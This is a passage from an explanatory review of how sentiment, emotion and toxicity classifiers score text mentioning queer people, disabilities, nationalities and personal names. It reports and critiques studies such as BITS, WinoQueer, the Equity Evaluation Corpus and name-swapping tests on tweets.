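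These averages may not mean that the services favour queer people. Most of the templates' emotion words are negative, so most of the sentences are too. If an extra descriptor pulls a sentence's score towards neutral, people with more descriptors will get a higher average. Amazon's results for non-binary people fit this explanation, because sentences about them were less likely to be either negative or positive than those about cisgender queer people. Separate averages for positive and negative sentences would help settle the question.

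Scores also differed among queer people, which the overall averages do not show. Google's service gave sentences about queer women an average score of −0.250, compared with −0.201 for queer men. IBM's service gave an average of −0.510 for people described as transgender and −0.445 for those described as cisgender.

LIWC, a word list popular in social science, was the only tool with an overall bias against queer people. The bias came mainly from sentence length rather than from the identity terms in the test. Of those terms, LIWC's dictionary gave an emotional value only to "loving", which it scored as positive. LIWC measures the proportion of a text's words that are emotional, so one positive word counts for 20% of a five-word sentence but only 12.5% of an eight-word one. Writers usually mention that someone is gay or transgender but not that someone is straight or cisgender, which makes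 sentences about queer people longer.

### "Gay", "homosexual" and "queer"

Terms with similar meanings can get quite different scores, and their order varies between tools. In 2017, Google's service scored "homosexual" lower than "gay", and "gay" lower than "queer". In Ungless and colleagues' test, IBM's service scored "gay" lower than "homosexual", with averages of −0.502 and −0.406. That difference of almost 0.1 is larger than the difference between the service's scores for queer and non-queer people.

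Word lists also disagree. SentiStrength lists both "gay" and "queer" as negative. VADER and AFINN contain neither word, but they list "straight" as positive, presumably because of its other meanings. Replacing "straight" with "gay" would therefore lower a sentence's score under all three lists.

The words also differ in how often people write them, and probably in who writes them and why. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) counted words in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books. "Gay" appeared 82,133 times, "homosexual" 15,121 times and "heterosexual" 6,406 times. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) found that variants of "gay" appeared almost six times as often as variants of "homosexual" in *New York Times* text from 1986 to 2015, and that "pansexual" appeared 22 times. A classifier trained on text like this sees far more examples of "gay"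 than of its alternatives.

No pair of terms fully represents sexual orientation in a test. "Heterosexual" is rare and formal, so comparing it with "gay" mixes the effect of orientation with that of register. "Straight" is more common, but it has other meanings.

### Sexual orientation in newer models

The fourteen classifiers that Kardkovács and colleagues tested failed an average of 17% of test cases about sexual orientation, compared with 11% for age. The rates ranged from 5.9% to 44.8%. The cardiffnlp model that did best on age failed 20.2% of the sexual orientation cases, so a good result for one attribute does not reliably predict a good result for another.

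Part of the difference between the attributes could come from the test design. Each orientation case compared four groups (straight, gay, lesbian and bisexual), which gives six pairs that could fail, while each age case had only three pairs. But the same classifiers also failed more often on orientation (about 18% on average) than on age (about 13%) in CrowS-Pairs, an older collection written by crowdworkers in which every case has just two versions.

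Some of the generated pairs are flawed. One compares a gay man with a heterosexual woman, so gender could explain a change in label. Another compares a gay couple and a lesbian couple exchanging vows, so it can't show whether the classifier treats either differently from a straight couple. As with age, the failure rates don't show which group got the lower score.

Kardkovács and colleagues also tested three small language models. Phi-3-mini failed 19.2% of the cases about sexual orientation, Mistral-7B 21.8%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 9.6%. Switching from a fine-tuned classifier to a prompted language model therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem, at least with models of this size.

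Research on larger language models has mostly studied stereotypes rather than how the models label sentiment. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found that survey questions drew more negative stereotypes about these minorities from both people and language models.

*WinoQueer* (2023) measures how often a language model rates an offensive statement as more likely when it is about an LGBTQ+ person than when it is about a straight one. A score of 50 means no preference, and the average for 20 models was 66.5. Two later studies applied the method to other languages. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), eight older models averaged 49.3. Scores on the Dutch version, *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), averaged about 56 across identities, but ranged from about 36 for gay people to 74 for transgender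 people.

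## Sentences that mention disability

Czarnowska and colleagues found more bias for disability than for any of the other six attributes, but their published results don't show which disabilities or phrases lowered the scores. Two other studies, from 2020 and 2023, provide that detail.

### Recommended and non-recommended phrases

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) collects 56 English phrases for people with disabilities. Using guidelines from three US organisations, it divides them into recommended phrases, such as "a deaf person" and "a wheelchair user", and non-recommended ones, such as "a deaf and dumb person" and "a wheelchair-bound person". The non-recommended list includes slurs, but also well-meant terms such as "a differently abled person". For comparison, the paper adds "a person without a disability"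 (recommended) and "a normal person" (non-recommended).

They then ran a Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis, replacing "he" or "she" with each phrase in 1,000 sentences from Reddit. Google's sentiment service scored the results from −1 to 1, and Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored them from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change for some categories.

| Category | Sentiment, recommended | Sentiment, non-recommended | Toxicity, recommended | Toxicity, non-recommended |
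|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Sight | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Without a disability | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All phrases | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

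As expected, the non-recommended phrases, which include slurs, raised toxicity much more than the recommended ones. The two groups lowered sentiment by similar amounts on average. "A person without a disability" also lowered sentiment by 0.05, slightly more than the average recommended phrase. Much of the drop may therefore come from replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase, or from the word "disability". "A normal person", which doesn't contain that word, lowered sentiment by 0.02.

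Some categories scored clearly below both comparison phrases, though not always because of the phrases one would expect. "A person with Down's syndrome" lowered sentiment by 0.14, while an old slur for the same people lowered it by only 0.01. The largest drop, 0.27, was for "an invalid", which is spelled the same as the adjective meaning "not valid". Each figure comes from a single phrase, so it may reflect an oddity of that phrase.

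The paper's best-known examples show much larger effects. Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Even "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" scored 0.54. But in the Reddit sentences, recommended phrases about mental health raised the toxicity score by only 0.02 on average. Like the reporters' examples from 2017, these very short sentences exaggerate the effect on ordinary comments.

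### The words around mentions of mental illness

Hutchinson and colleagues also searched a public collection of online comments for a possible source of the association. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, people had labelled 21% toxic, compared with 8% of the whole collection.

The researchers compared comments that mentioned mental illness with comments that didn't, to find which words were more common in the first group. Each group had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so that toxicity alone could not explain the differences. They scored each word by how over-represented it was, and counted scores above 1.96 as statistically significant. "Treatment" scored 9.6, but "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2. To balance the sample, the researchers had to repeat each toxic comment about mental illness almost four times on average, which makes the scores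 look more significant than they are. The highest scores are probably far enough above 1.96 to remain significant anyway.

A classifier trained on such text could learn to associate mental illness with homelessness, gun violence and addiction. This plausibly explains Perspective's scores, but it doesn't show what text Google trained its sentiment service on.

The researchers found a different pattern in BERT. They had it complete sentences such as "A person with epilepsy is ___", then put each suggested word into "A person is ___" and scored the result with Google's service, so the disability phrase could not affect the score. For people without a disability, 18% of the suggestions scored as negative. The share was 35% for mobility and 28% for hearing. It was 9% for Down's syndrome, which had the largest drop among the recommended phrases in the sentiment test. A classifier built on BERT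 could therefore be biased against different groups than Google's service is.

### "Blind" and "deaf" in a word list

The cause is easier to find when a tool scores text from a word list. In *Counting Feeling*, Moro explains that TextBlob's main sentiment function looks up each word in a list of 2,918 entries, ignores words that aren't there, and averages the values of the rest. The list's creators assigned many of the values by hand, starting with common adjectives from book reviews.

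A copy of the list, Debian's *en-sentiment.xml*, gives "disabled" a value of −0.2. "Blind" has a value of −0.5 in each of its three entries, which cover being unable to see, being unwilling to understand, and lacking evidence, as in "blind faith". "Deaf" is missing from its place in the alphabetical list.

Applying these values to one sentence gives the following scores:

| Sentence | Values found | Score |
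|---|---|---|
| My neighbour is a delightful person. | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| My deaf neighbour is a delightful person. | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| My disabled neighbour is a delightful person. | −0.2 and 1.0 | 0.40 |
| My blind neighbour is a delightful person. | −0.5 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

Because TextBlob averages the values, "blind" can also raise a score. "Boring" has a value of −1.0, so "My neighbour is a boring person" scores −1.00, but "My blind neighbour is a boring person" scores −0.75. A tester who averaged signed gaps over positive and negative sentences would therefore underestimate the word's effect.

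VADER's values also come from people. According to sentibank, an online collection of sentiment dictionaries, ten people rated each word from −4 to +4. On social media posts, VADER did better than individual human raters, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.84. A tool can be accurate overall and still give some words questionable values.

### The BITS corpus

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested TextBlob, VADER, Google's service and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a set of sentences called the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS). The set had 1,126 sentences in an earlier version and 1,920 in this one. It uses ten templates, half of them neutral, such as "I have a [group] friend", and half with an emotion or event word, such as "The dinner with my [group] sibling was [event word]". The slot takes five terms from each of four groups:

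- **Clinical terms:** autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss, visual impairment
- **Everyday terms:** autistic, physically handicapped, mentally handicapped, deaf, blind
- **Terms for people without a disability:** neurotypical, enabled, non-disabled, visually enabled, allistic (not autistic)
- **Common adjectives:** good, new, great, big, high

Another 420 control sentences have no group term. The table shows how much each group of terms changed the average sentiment score relative to these controls.

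| Tool | Clinical | Everyday | Without a disability | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

VADER reacted mostly to clinical terms and TextBlob only to everyday ones, presumably because their word lists differ. A tester who used only clinical terms would have found no bias in TextBlob. DistilBERT reacted to both kinds.

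Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased, but their evidence of bias in Google's service is weak. Adjectives such as "good" and "great" lowered its score more than the clinical terms did. The researchers tested for significance against control sentences with no group term, so a significant difference could reflect the effect of adding any word. A comparison with the terms for people without a disability would have been fairer.

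They also report that 17% of VADER's sentences moved from positive to negative for one kind of disability term and 47% for the other. The text gives the higher figure for everyday terms, but the table gives it for clinical terms, and the table's version fits VADER's scores better. As in Prabhakaran and colleagues' test, these are percentages of the sentences that got the label in at least one version, not of all sentences.

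The researchers tested two versions of Toxic-BERT, a toxicity classifier, on the same sentences. Everyday terms raised the average score by 0.06 in the original version and by 0.10 in the version trained to reduce bias. Clinical terms raised it by only 0.01 in both, the same as terms for people without a disability.

### Separating the conversation from the term

Posts about disability often describe pain, discrimination or fights with officials. A low average score for them could therefore reflect what people wrote rather than a bias in the tool. To separate the two, Venkit and colleagues collected posts and comments from a disability forum on Reddit, as well as tweets containing "disability" or "disabled". They replaced these words with the terms from each of the four BITS groups, which gave 4,201 sentences, and made a control version that mentioned no group.

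A classifier might give a low sentiment score to "Nobody at the station would help the disabled passenger" because of the complaint or because of the word "disabled." If the word is the cause, the score should rise when "disabled" is removed or replaced with "non-disabled"; otherwise it should stay low.

The researchers report that the control versions scored as neutral, though without giving the figures. These are the averages for the other versions:

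| Tool | Clinical | Everyday | Without a disability | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.27 | −0.13 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| TextBlob | +0.05 | −0.18 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Google | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| DistilBERT | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

VADER scored the clinical terms 0.29 lower than the terms for people without a disability. The gap was 0.32 for DistilBERT and 0.08 for Google. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the tools, not the conversations.

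This is a good design, but TextBlob's results don't fit it. In the BITS templates, neither clinical terms nor terms for people without a disability changed TextBlob's average score. Since the tool mostly ignores context, swapping one kind for the other in a real post should make little difference either. Yet the averages for the posts differ by 0.27. Perhaps the changes in the templates cancelled out, or perhaps the researchers didn't use exactly the same posts for every group, which would weaken the comparison for the other tools too.

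A neutral average also doesn't mean that the conversations were neutral, because happy and angry posts can balance each other.

In the toxicity models, everyday terms had a far larger effect in real posts than in templates. The original Toxic-BERT gave posts with these terms an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for posts with terms for people without a disability. The other version gave 0.25 and 0.06. Clinical terms again made little difference. People use "blind" and "deaf" in insults more often than "visual impairment" and "hearing loss", which may explain why everyday terms had more effect than clinical ones.

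### Terms that are negative in themselves

The main objection to all these tests is that some descriptors name an illness, a loss or pain. Sentiment labels often cover both a writer's tone and whether the events described are good or bad. "My brother lost his sight last year" contains no emotional word, but most people would call it bad news, so a negative label is arguably correct. On this view, a lower score for "depression" than for "neurotypical" reflects the meaning of the words rather than prejudice.

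The usual argument is that a classifier should label a neutral statement about a person as neutral. "The blind man next door called about the parcel" mentions blindness only to identify the man, who may have been blind all his life. A classifier that labels the sentence negative has treated a description as if it were news of a loss. This argument seems right for the BITS template "I have a [group] friend", but it is less convincing when a sentence reports the condition as news.

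Depression, deafness and wheelchair use are test cases for the two positions. The objection is strongest for depression, because feeling bad is part of the condition. Deafness is harder to call negative, since many deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language. The phrase "a wheelchair user" describes only how someone gets around.

The recommended phrases about mental health, which include "a person with depression", lowered sentiment scores by 0.03 in Google's service. This drop falls between those for the two phrases about people without a disability, so it shows no clear bias. VADER's drop of 0.25 for clinical terms is much larger, but those terms contain "depression", "disorder", "deficit" and "loss", which are negative in most contexts. The drop could still harm people whose posts mention a diagnosis, but it is weak evidence of a negative association with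 disabled people in particular. Separate results for each term, and for the neutral templates alone, would help to settle this.

Recommended phrases for deafness lowered sentiment by only 0.02 in Google's service, and TextBlob's list has no value for "deaf", so the evidence of sentiment bias is thin. Perspective, however, gave "I am a deaf person" a toxicity score of 0.44. This was clearly an error, because the sentence would not be abusive even if deafness were a misfortune.

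**Wheelchair use.** The recommended mobility phrases lowered sentiment by 0.11, which was 0.06 to 0.09 more than the phrases about people without a disability. The non-recommended phrases, which include "a person confined to a wheelchair", lowered it by only 0.03. If the classifier were responding to meaning, the phrases about confinement should have scored worse. One of the three recommended phrases was "a person who walks with a limp", but it would have had to lower sentiment by 0.33 to produce the whole average by itself. Meaning therefore does not seem to explain the result, although the gap is small on a scale from −1 to 1.

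The results for everyday terms are also fairly convincing evidence of bias. TextBlob gives "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50, although the sentence is a plain description. DistilBERT's scores drop by an average of 0.15 for everyday terms, compared with 0.06 for people without a disability. This drop is also hard to explain by the terms' meaning, since none of the five refers to pain, although two contain the dated word "handicapped", which a reader might reasonably find negative.

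### Newer models

Most recent research on disability has looked at how models detect abuse rather than how they label sentiment. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 comments that were ableist (hostile or demeaning towards disabled people) and 25 that were not. On average, disabled people rated the toxicity of the ableist comments at 7.07 out of 10, while three commercial toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, rated it at 2.46. The classifiers also scored the other 25 comments lower than disabled people did, so their main error here was missing abuse rather than finding it in harmless statements.

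In the study, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude underrated toxicity. But when asked about ableism, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher ratings than disabled people did, especially for comments that weren't ableist. This is limited evidence that the models overreact to disability terms, because the study had only 25 non-ableist comments and some of them were unrelated to disability.

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four language models tended to rely on keywords to identify text that was ableist towards autistic people, and often missed harmful meanings that depended on context. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of several commercial moderation services, found that most did not reliably detect hate against disabled people. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five such services and found that they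 often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech, while missing hate expressed indirectly.

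## Names and nationality

A text can signal nationality through a country's name, a personal name common in that country, or regional vocabulary. Czarnowska and colleagues found only a weak effect when they pooled country names by GDP, but a single country's name can change a score a lot. In its official description of *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a two-class sentiment classifier, Hugging Face warns that the model gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 when the country is Afghanistan.

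The most detailed evidence on nationality comes from swapping personal names, because many posts about a person from Afghanistan give the person's name but most don't mention the country.

### Swapping names in real tweets

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, ran a substitution test on four widely downloaded Twitter classifiers from cardiffnlp. These label sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. The test had four steps:

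1. The researchers took 8,891 English tweets, a random tenth of the English part of an existing collection.
2. A program searched the tweets for personal names. In a manual check of 100 tweets in which it had found a name, it was right 88% of the time.
3. The researchers replaced each name with a random common name from a given country, keeping the gender the same. They made 50 versions of each tweet for each country, using lists of about 44,000 first and last names from Wikidata.
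4. They ran the classifiers on the originals and on all the new versions, then compared how many tweets got each label.

The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes the changes to "certain country names". The published table reports swaps of personal names, so it shows how the classifiers' output changes when a text contains, for example, a typically Moroccan name rather than the word "Morocco".

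These are the results for nine of the fifteen countries in that table. Each figure is the percentage change in the number of tweets with that label, compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Negative | Positive | Joy | Optimism | Anger | Sadness | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4 | −4.6 | −2.1 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +6.4 | +23.5 |
| United States | +5.0 | −4.9 | −2.3 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +6.5 | +22.0 |
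| India | +7.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.1 | +8.7 | +5.0 | +10.0 |
| Germany | +6.4 | −5.3 | 0.0 | −4.8 | −0.2 | +4.7 | +19.0 |
| France | +7.7 | −4.0 | +0.9 | −5.1 | −2.5 | +3.8 | +10.5 |
| Spain | +6.0 | −6.5 | +1.7 | −13.0 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +6.0 |
| Poland | +3.4 | −6.3 | +2.0 | −13.7 | −2.4 | +5.1 | +9.5 |
| Turkey | +6.8 | −4.7 | +0.2 | −11.9 | +4.8 | +1.7 | +7.5 |
| Morocco | +4.2 | −5.2 | −9.0 | −33.2 | +60.3 | −17.4 | +2.0 |

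### What the percentages mean

Names from every country, including Britain and the United States, made the tweets look more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes think the swaps produce slightly unnatural tweets, a common weakness of substitution tests. The 12% of detections that were wrong would add to the problem, because the program then put a person's name where none belonged. Only the differences between countries' figures are therefore informative about bias.

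The five English-speaking countries in the full table give a rough idea of how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. Their common names overlap a lot, so a classifier should treat them almost identically, yet their changes in anger range from +1.0% to +4.0%. The gap between France and Poland is well within that range, but Morocco's 60.3% increase is far outside it. Compared with British names, Moroccan names produced 56% more anger labels and 34% fewer optimism labels. Turkish names had nothing like this effect on anger, so it doesn't extend to every country with a mostly Muslim population. Separate results for each name would show whether the whole Moroccan list caused the effect or just a few names.

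The percentages are also relative to the number of tweets that originally had each label. Those numbers can be estimated from the table, because a tweet that gains one emotion label loses another, so the changes must cancel out. On this estimate, the classifier labelled about 18% of the original tweets angry, and Moroccan names raised the share to about 28%, a large shift for a tool that people use to track public anger.

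The same calculation makes the hate results look much weaker. In the full table, the changes in hate labels are all multiples of 0.5%. With 50 versions of each tweet, this pattern fits a test set of about 520 tweets with names, only four of which the classifier originally labelled as hate. If so, the 23.5% increase for British names amounts to about one extra tweet labelled as hate.

Differences in sentiment are small too. Negative labels made up about a fifth of the originals, so even the 7.9% increase for Indian names is less than two percentage points. Moroccan names led to fewer negative labels than British ones, but also to fewer positive ones. The probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative" fell by an average of 1.43 percentage points for British names, 2.04 for Moroccan names and 2.70 for Indian names, on a scale from −100 to 100. Barriere and Cifuentes write that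 the classifiers disfavour names from less Westernised countries, often by a large margin. That is true of Moroccan names in the emotion classifier, but it overstates the results for sentiment.

A difference in hate labels doesn't by itself show which group benefits. A classifier that labels fewer tweets as hate when they contain Moroccan names might be missing real abuse of Moroccans, a risk that *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) points out. Or it might be making fewer false accusations. The tweets had no correct labels to check against, so the test can't show which is happening.

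### Perplexity as an explanation

Barriere and Cifuentes suggest that a name gets a more positive score if it appeared often in the network's pretraining data. They measure familiarity with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a sentence a lower probability.

Networks such as RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, so the calculation hides one token at a time and records the probability that the network gives to the correct token. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) of the sentence:

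PLL(S) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | S without wᵢ), summed over every token i

It is a "pseudo" likelihood because the network predicts each token from the words on both sides, and such probabilities don't multiply to the true probability of the sentence. Reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity. (The paper prints its formula for PLL with a minus sign, so it actually gives the log-perplexity.)

Suppose the network is filling in the name in "Thanks for the lift, [name]", and gives one name a probability of 0.01 and another 0.0001. The logarithms are −4.6 and −9.2, so the second name makes the log-perplexity 4.6 higher than the first does. The total may also change because the name affects how well the network predicts the other words.

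The researchers first correlated perplexity with the sentiment classifier's probabilities across all the tweets, in English and in machine translations. The table shows the results for four of the eight languages. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Language | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.11 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
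| Hindi | −0.11 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| Basque | +0.25 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Maori | +0.35 | −0.36 | +0.06 |

The model was more likely to label unexpected tweets neutral in familiar languages, and negative in Basque and Maori, which the researchers treat as unknown to the model. This suggests that a classifier can label unfamiliar text negative regardless of its content. But the perplexity formula adds a term for every token, so longer tweets tend to have higher perplexity, and some of the correlation may come from length.

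Comparing versions of the same tweet avoids most of this problem, because only the name changes. These are the correlations between perplexity and each probability in that comparison:

| Names from | Positive sentiment | Joy | Optimism | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.18 | +0.07 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| United States | −0.18 | +0.08 | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| India | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
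| Morocco | −0.08 | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Overall | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Less expected names went with less positive sentiment for every country, as the familiarity explanation predicts. For emotions, less expected British names went with less optimism and slightly more joy, while the pattern was reversed for Moroccan and Indian names. Joy and optimism are both pleasant emotions but moved in opposite directions, so familiarity can't simply make a classifier's output more pleasant.

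The correlations are also weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The square of −0.14 is about 0.02, so perplexity explains about 2% of the variation in positive sentiment. For anger, where swapping names had the largest effect, it explains less than 0.1%. In a poster about the study, Barriere and Cifuentes acknowledge that perplexity "does not fully explain negative bias".

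Perplexity might still explain the gaps between countries better than it explains differences among names from one country. To check, a tester could compare British and Moroccan names that have the same perplexity in the same tweets. If the gap in anger disappeared, unfamiliarity would be a good explanation. If it remained, the cause would more likely be what people write about people with such names.

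There is some evidence for that second cause. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) examined pretrained networks in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German and Turkish. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a small sentiment classifier on top of it, using text unrelated to nationality. They reported that the resulting preferences between nationalities fitted each language's historical and political context. For English BERT, these preferences also correlated well with bias in the pretraining text. The tests used nationalities, not personal names, so they don't explain the Moroccan result directly.

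### The language around the name

Names from English-speaking countries might score well in these tests simply because the tweets are in English. *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?* examined this by swapping names in tweets in ten languages, including Arabic, Polish and Turkish, and scoring them with cardiffnlp's multilingual sentiment classifier. The model tended to give more favorable scores when the name matched the language of the tweet. A Spanish name would therefore tend to score better relative to other names in a Spanish tweet than in an English one.

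This fits the idea that familiarity matters, since Spanish names are more expected in Spanish text. Someone who tested only English tweets might conclude that the classifier favours English-speaking countries in general, but a company using it on Spanish tweets would see a different bias. The people most at risk are those with foreign names, wherever they live, which is why Barriere and Cifuentes call the pattern xenophobia. However, they adjusted the scores separately for each language, so the comparison shows which names did relatively well but not how large the gaps were. It also covers only bias towards people mentioned in tweets, not errors on text by non-native writers.

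Familiarity with the language doesn't fully explain the differences either. The same study tested a classifier that predicts whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal. In English comments, British men's names lowered the balance of support over opposition by 0.55, Moroccan men's names by 1.44 and Italian men's names by 1.82. Italian names had the largest effect here, but they had no comparable effect on anger in the emotion classifier. A list of favoured and disfavoured countries from one classifier may therefore not hold for another.

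### Two nationalities in one language

Bengali is useful for separating nationality from language because most of its speakers are either Bangladeshi or Indian. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) audited 13 Bengali sentiment tools from two public software sites. The tools ranged from simple statistical models to neural networks.

The test used 13,528 pairs of sentences that named one nationality or the other, and 8,834 pairs that differed only in regional vocabulary. For example, Bangladeshis usually call water "pani" and Indian Bengalis call it "jol". The researchers used a Wilcoxon test to compare each tool's scores, then repeated it on ten separate parts of the data. They counted a tool as biased only if the difference was significant in at least eight of the ten.

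Ten of the thirteen tools gave higher scores to Bangladeshi sentences, two gave higher scores to Indian ones, and one showed no consistent difference. This is good evidence that the tools score the two nationalities differently, but the counts don't show how large the differences were.

Das and colleagues explain that the western dialect, now associated with India, became the standard for printed Bengali under British rule, while people looked down on the eastern one. They conclude that the tools revive colonial hierarchies, so it is surprising that most of the tools favoured the Bangladeshi side, whose dialect had less prestige. If the training data were mainly Bangladeshi, that seems at least as plausible an explanation. The test sentences may have contributed too, because some came from Bangladesh's national encyclopedia and legal documents, where replacing "Bangladeshi" with "Indian"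 could produce odd or false statements.

Das and colleagues found no relationship between a tool's bias and its developers' nationality (p = 0.66). But they had this information for only seven tools, six of them from Bangladeshi developers, so they had almost no chance of detecting a relationship.

A single pair of sentences can be misleading. Over the full set of sentences in the same audit, one tool gave lower scores to Muslims. Yet it scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at 0.00003 with the word Hindus use for an elder sister and at 0.99 with the word Muslims use, which on its own would suggest a bias against Hindus.

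In a follow-up study, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) trained their own classifiers by fine-tuning two pretrained networks, multilingual BERT and the Bengali-specific BanglaBERT, on each of 19 sentiment datasets. Of the 38 resulting models, 19 favoured Bangladeshi sentences and ten favoured Indian ones.

| Pretrained network | Favoured Bangladeshi | Favoured Indian | No consistent preference |
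|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| BanglaBERT | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The overall lean towards Bangladesh almost disappeared with BanglaBERT, although most of the individual models still favoured one nationality. For one dataset, the multilingual BERT model favoured Indian sentences and the BanglaBERT model favoured Bangladeshi ones. A network made for the language may therefore reduce bias on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier will treat both nationalities alike.

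The result again depends on whether one compares scores, which showed a nationality bias in 76% of the models, or labels, which showed one in only 24%. Individual gaps could still be very large. One model gave "Water is an important element of the environment" a score of 0.98 with the Bangladeshi word for water and 0.11 with the Indian one, and labelled the second version negative.

### Prompted language models

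Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted to prompted language models and the names of countries and politicians. In their audit of 16 such models, Elbouanani and colleagues also tested whether prompts in Chinese or Russian would weaken the preference for Western countries. The scores were on average about 0.09 from zero, compared with 0.20 in English, but the overall preferences stayed the same. Chinese names of countries, companies and politicians scored 0.02 in English and −0.05 in Chinese, and Russian ones scored 0.00 in English and −0.03 in Russian.

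These differences are small, but they are the opposite of the pattern in multilingual tweets, where matching languages helped. The kind of name may explain this. An ordinary first name is more common in its own language, which could raise its score. A country name is associated with opinions and news coverage, which can lower its score in any language. Israel, for example, scored above average in three of the four tasks but −0.43 when the models judged whether a text described a breach of international law.

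Bias is not always greatest in English. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found less nationality bias in English than in other languages. That study had models make decisions rather than label sentiment, so its result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

The names of well-known people can bias a classifier, as the names of countries can. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven language models label the sentiment towards each politician in six languages. The labels varied with the politician's place on the political spectrum. CEA-List, the researchers' institute, reports in its summary, *analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, that replacing the real names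 with plausible fictional ones cut the bias by about half. So much of the effect came from who the politicians were.

None of these newer studies swaps the names of ordinary people in real posts, so it is still unclear whether today's language models would label a tweet angry more often because someone in it has a Moroccan name.

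## Which groups are labelled angry, afraid, sad or joyful

In Barriere and Cifuentes' test, Moroccan names raised the number of tweets labelled angry by 60%, but they changed the number labelled negative about as much as British names did. Such a difference may not show up in a sentiment score because anger, fear and sadness are all negative. Suppose a classifier gives a complaint from "my son" a probability of 0.6 for anger and 0.2 for sadness, and the same complaint from "my daughter" 0.2 for anger and 0.6 for sadness. Both complaints have a total negative probability of 0.8, so comparing only their sentiment would show no gap.

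People respond differently to anger and sadness. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) links anger with a desire for justice and sadness with seeing oneself as helpless. A company might offer an angry customer a refund and a sad one an apology. A moderator might see a threat in an angry post and a need for help in a sad one.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote the eleven templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus for a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets. The slot for a person takes 60 terms. Twenty are paired phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother", and 40 are first names, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Seven templates also take one of 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, which gives 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four, such as "[Person] has two children",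 express no emotion and add 240 sentences, for a total of 8,640.

Fifty teams submitted 219 systems. Each gave a text a score from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of one emotion or for sentiment. The teams did not know the corpus's purpose when they ran their systems on it, so they could not have tuned the systems to do well on it.

For gender, the researchers compared the score for each phrase referring to a woman with the score for its male counterpart, and the average score for women's names with the average for men's. This gave 1,584 pairs of scores per system. For race, they compared the average scores for Black and white names, which gave 144 pairs per system. They ran a paired t-test on each system for each attribute, 438 tests in all, and used a Bonferroni correction that lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. The table shows how many systems scored each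 group higher.

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gap (gender) | Higher for Black names | Higher for white names | No significant gap (race) |
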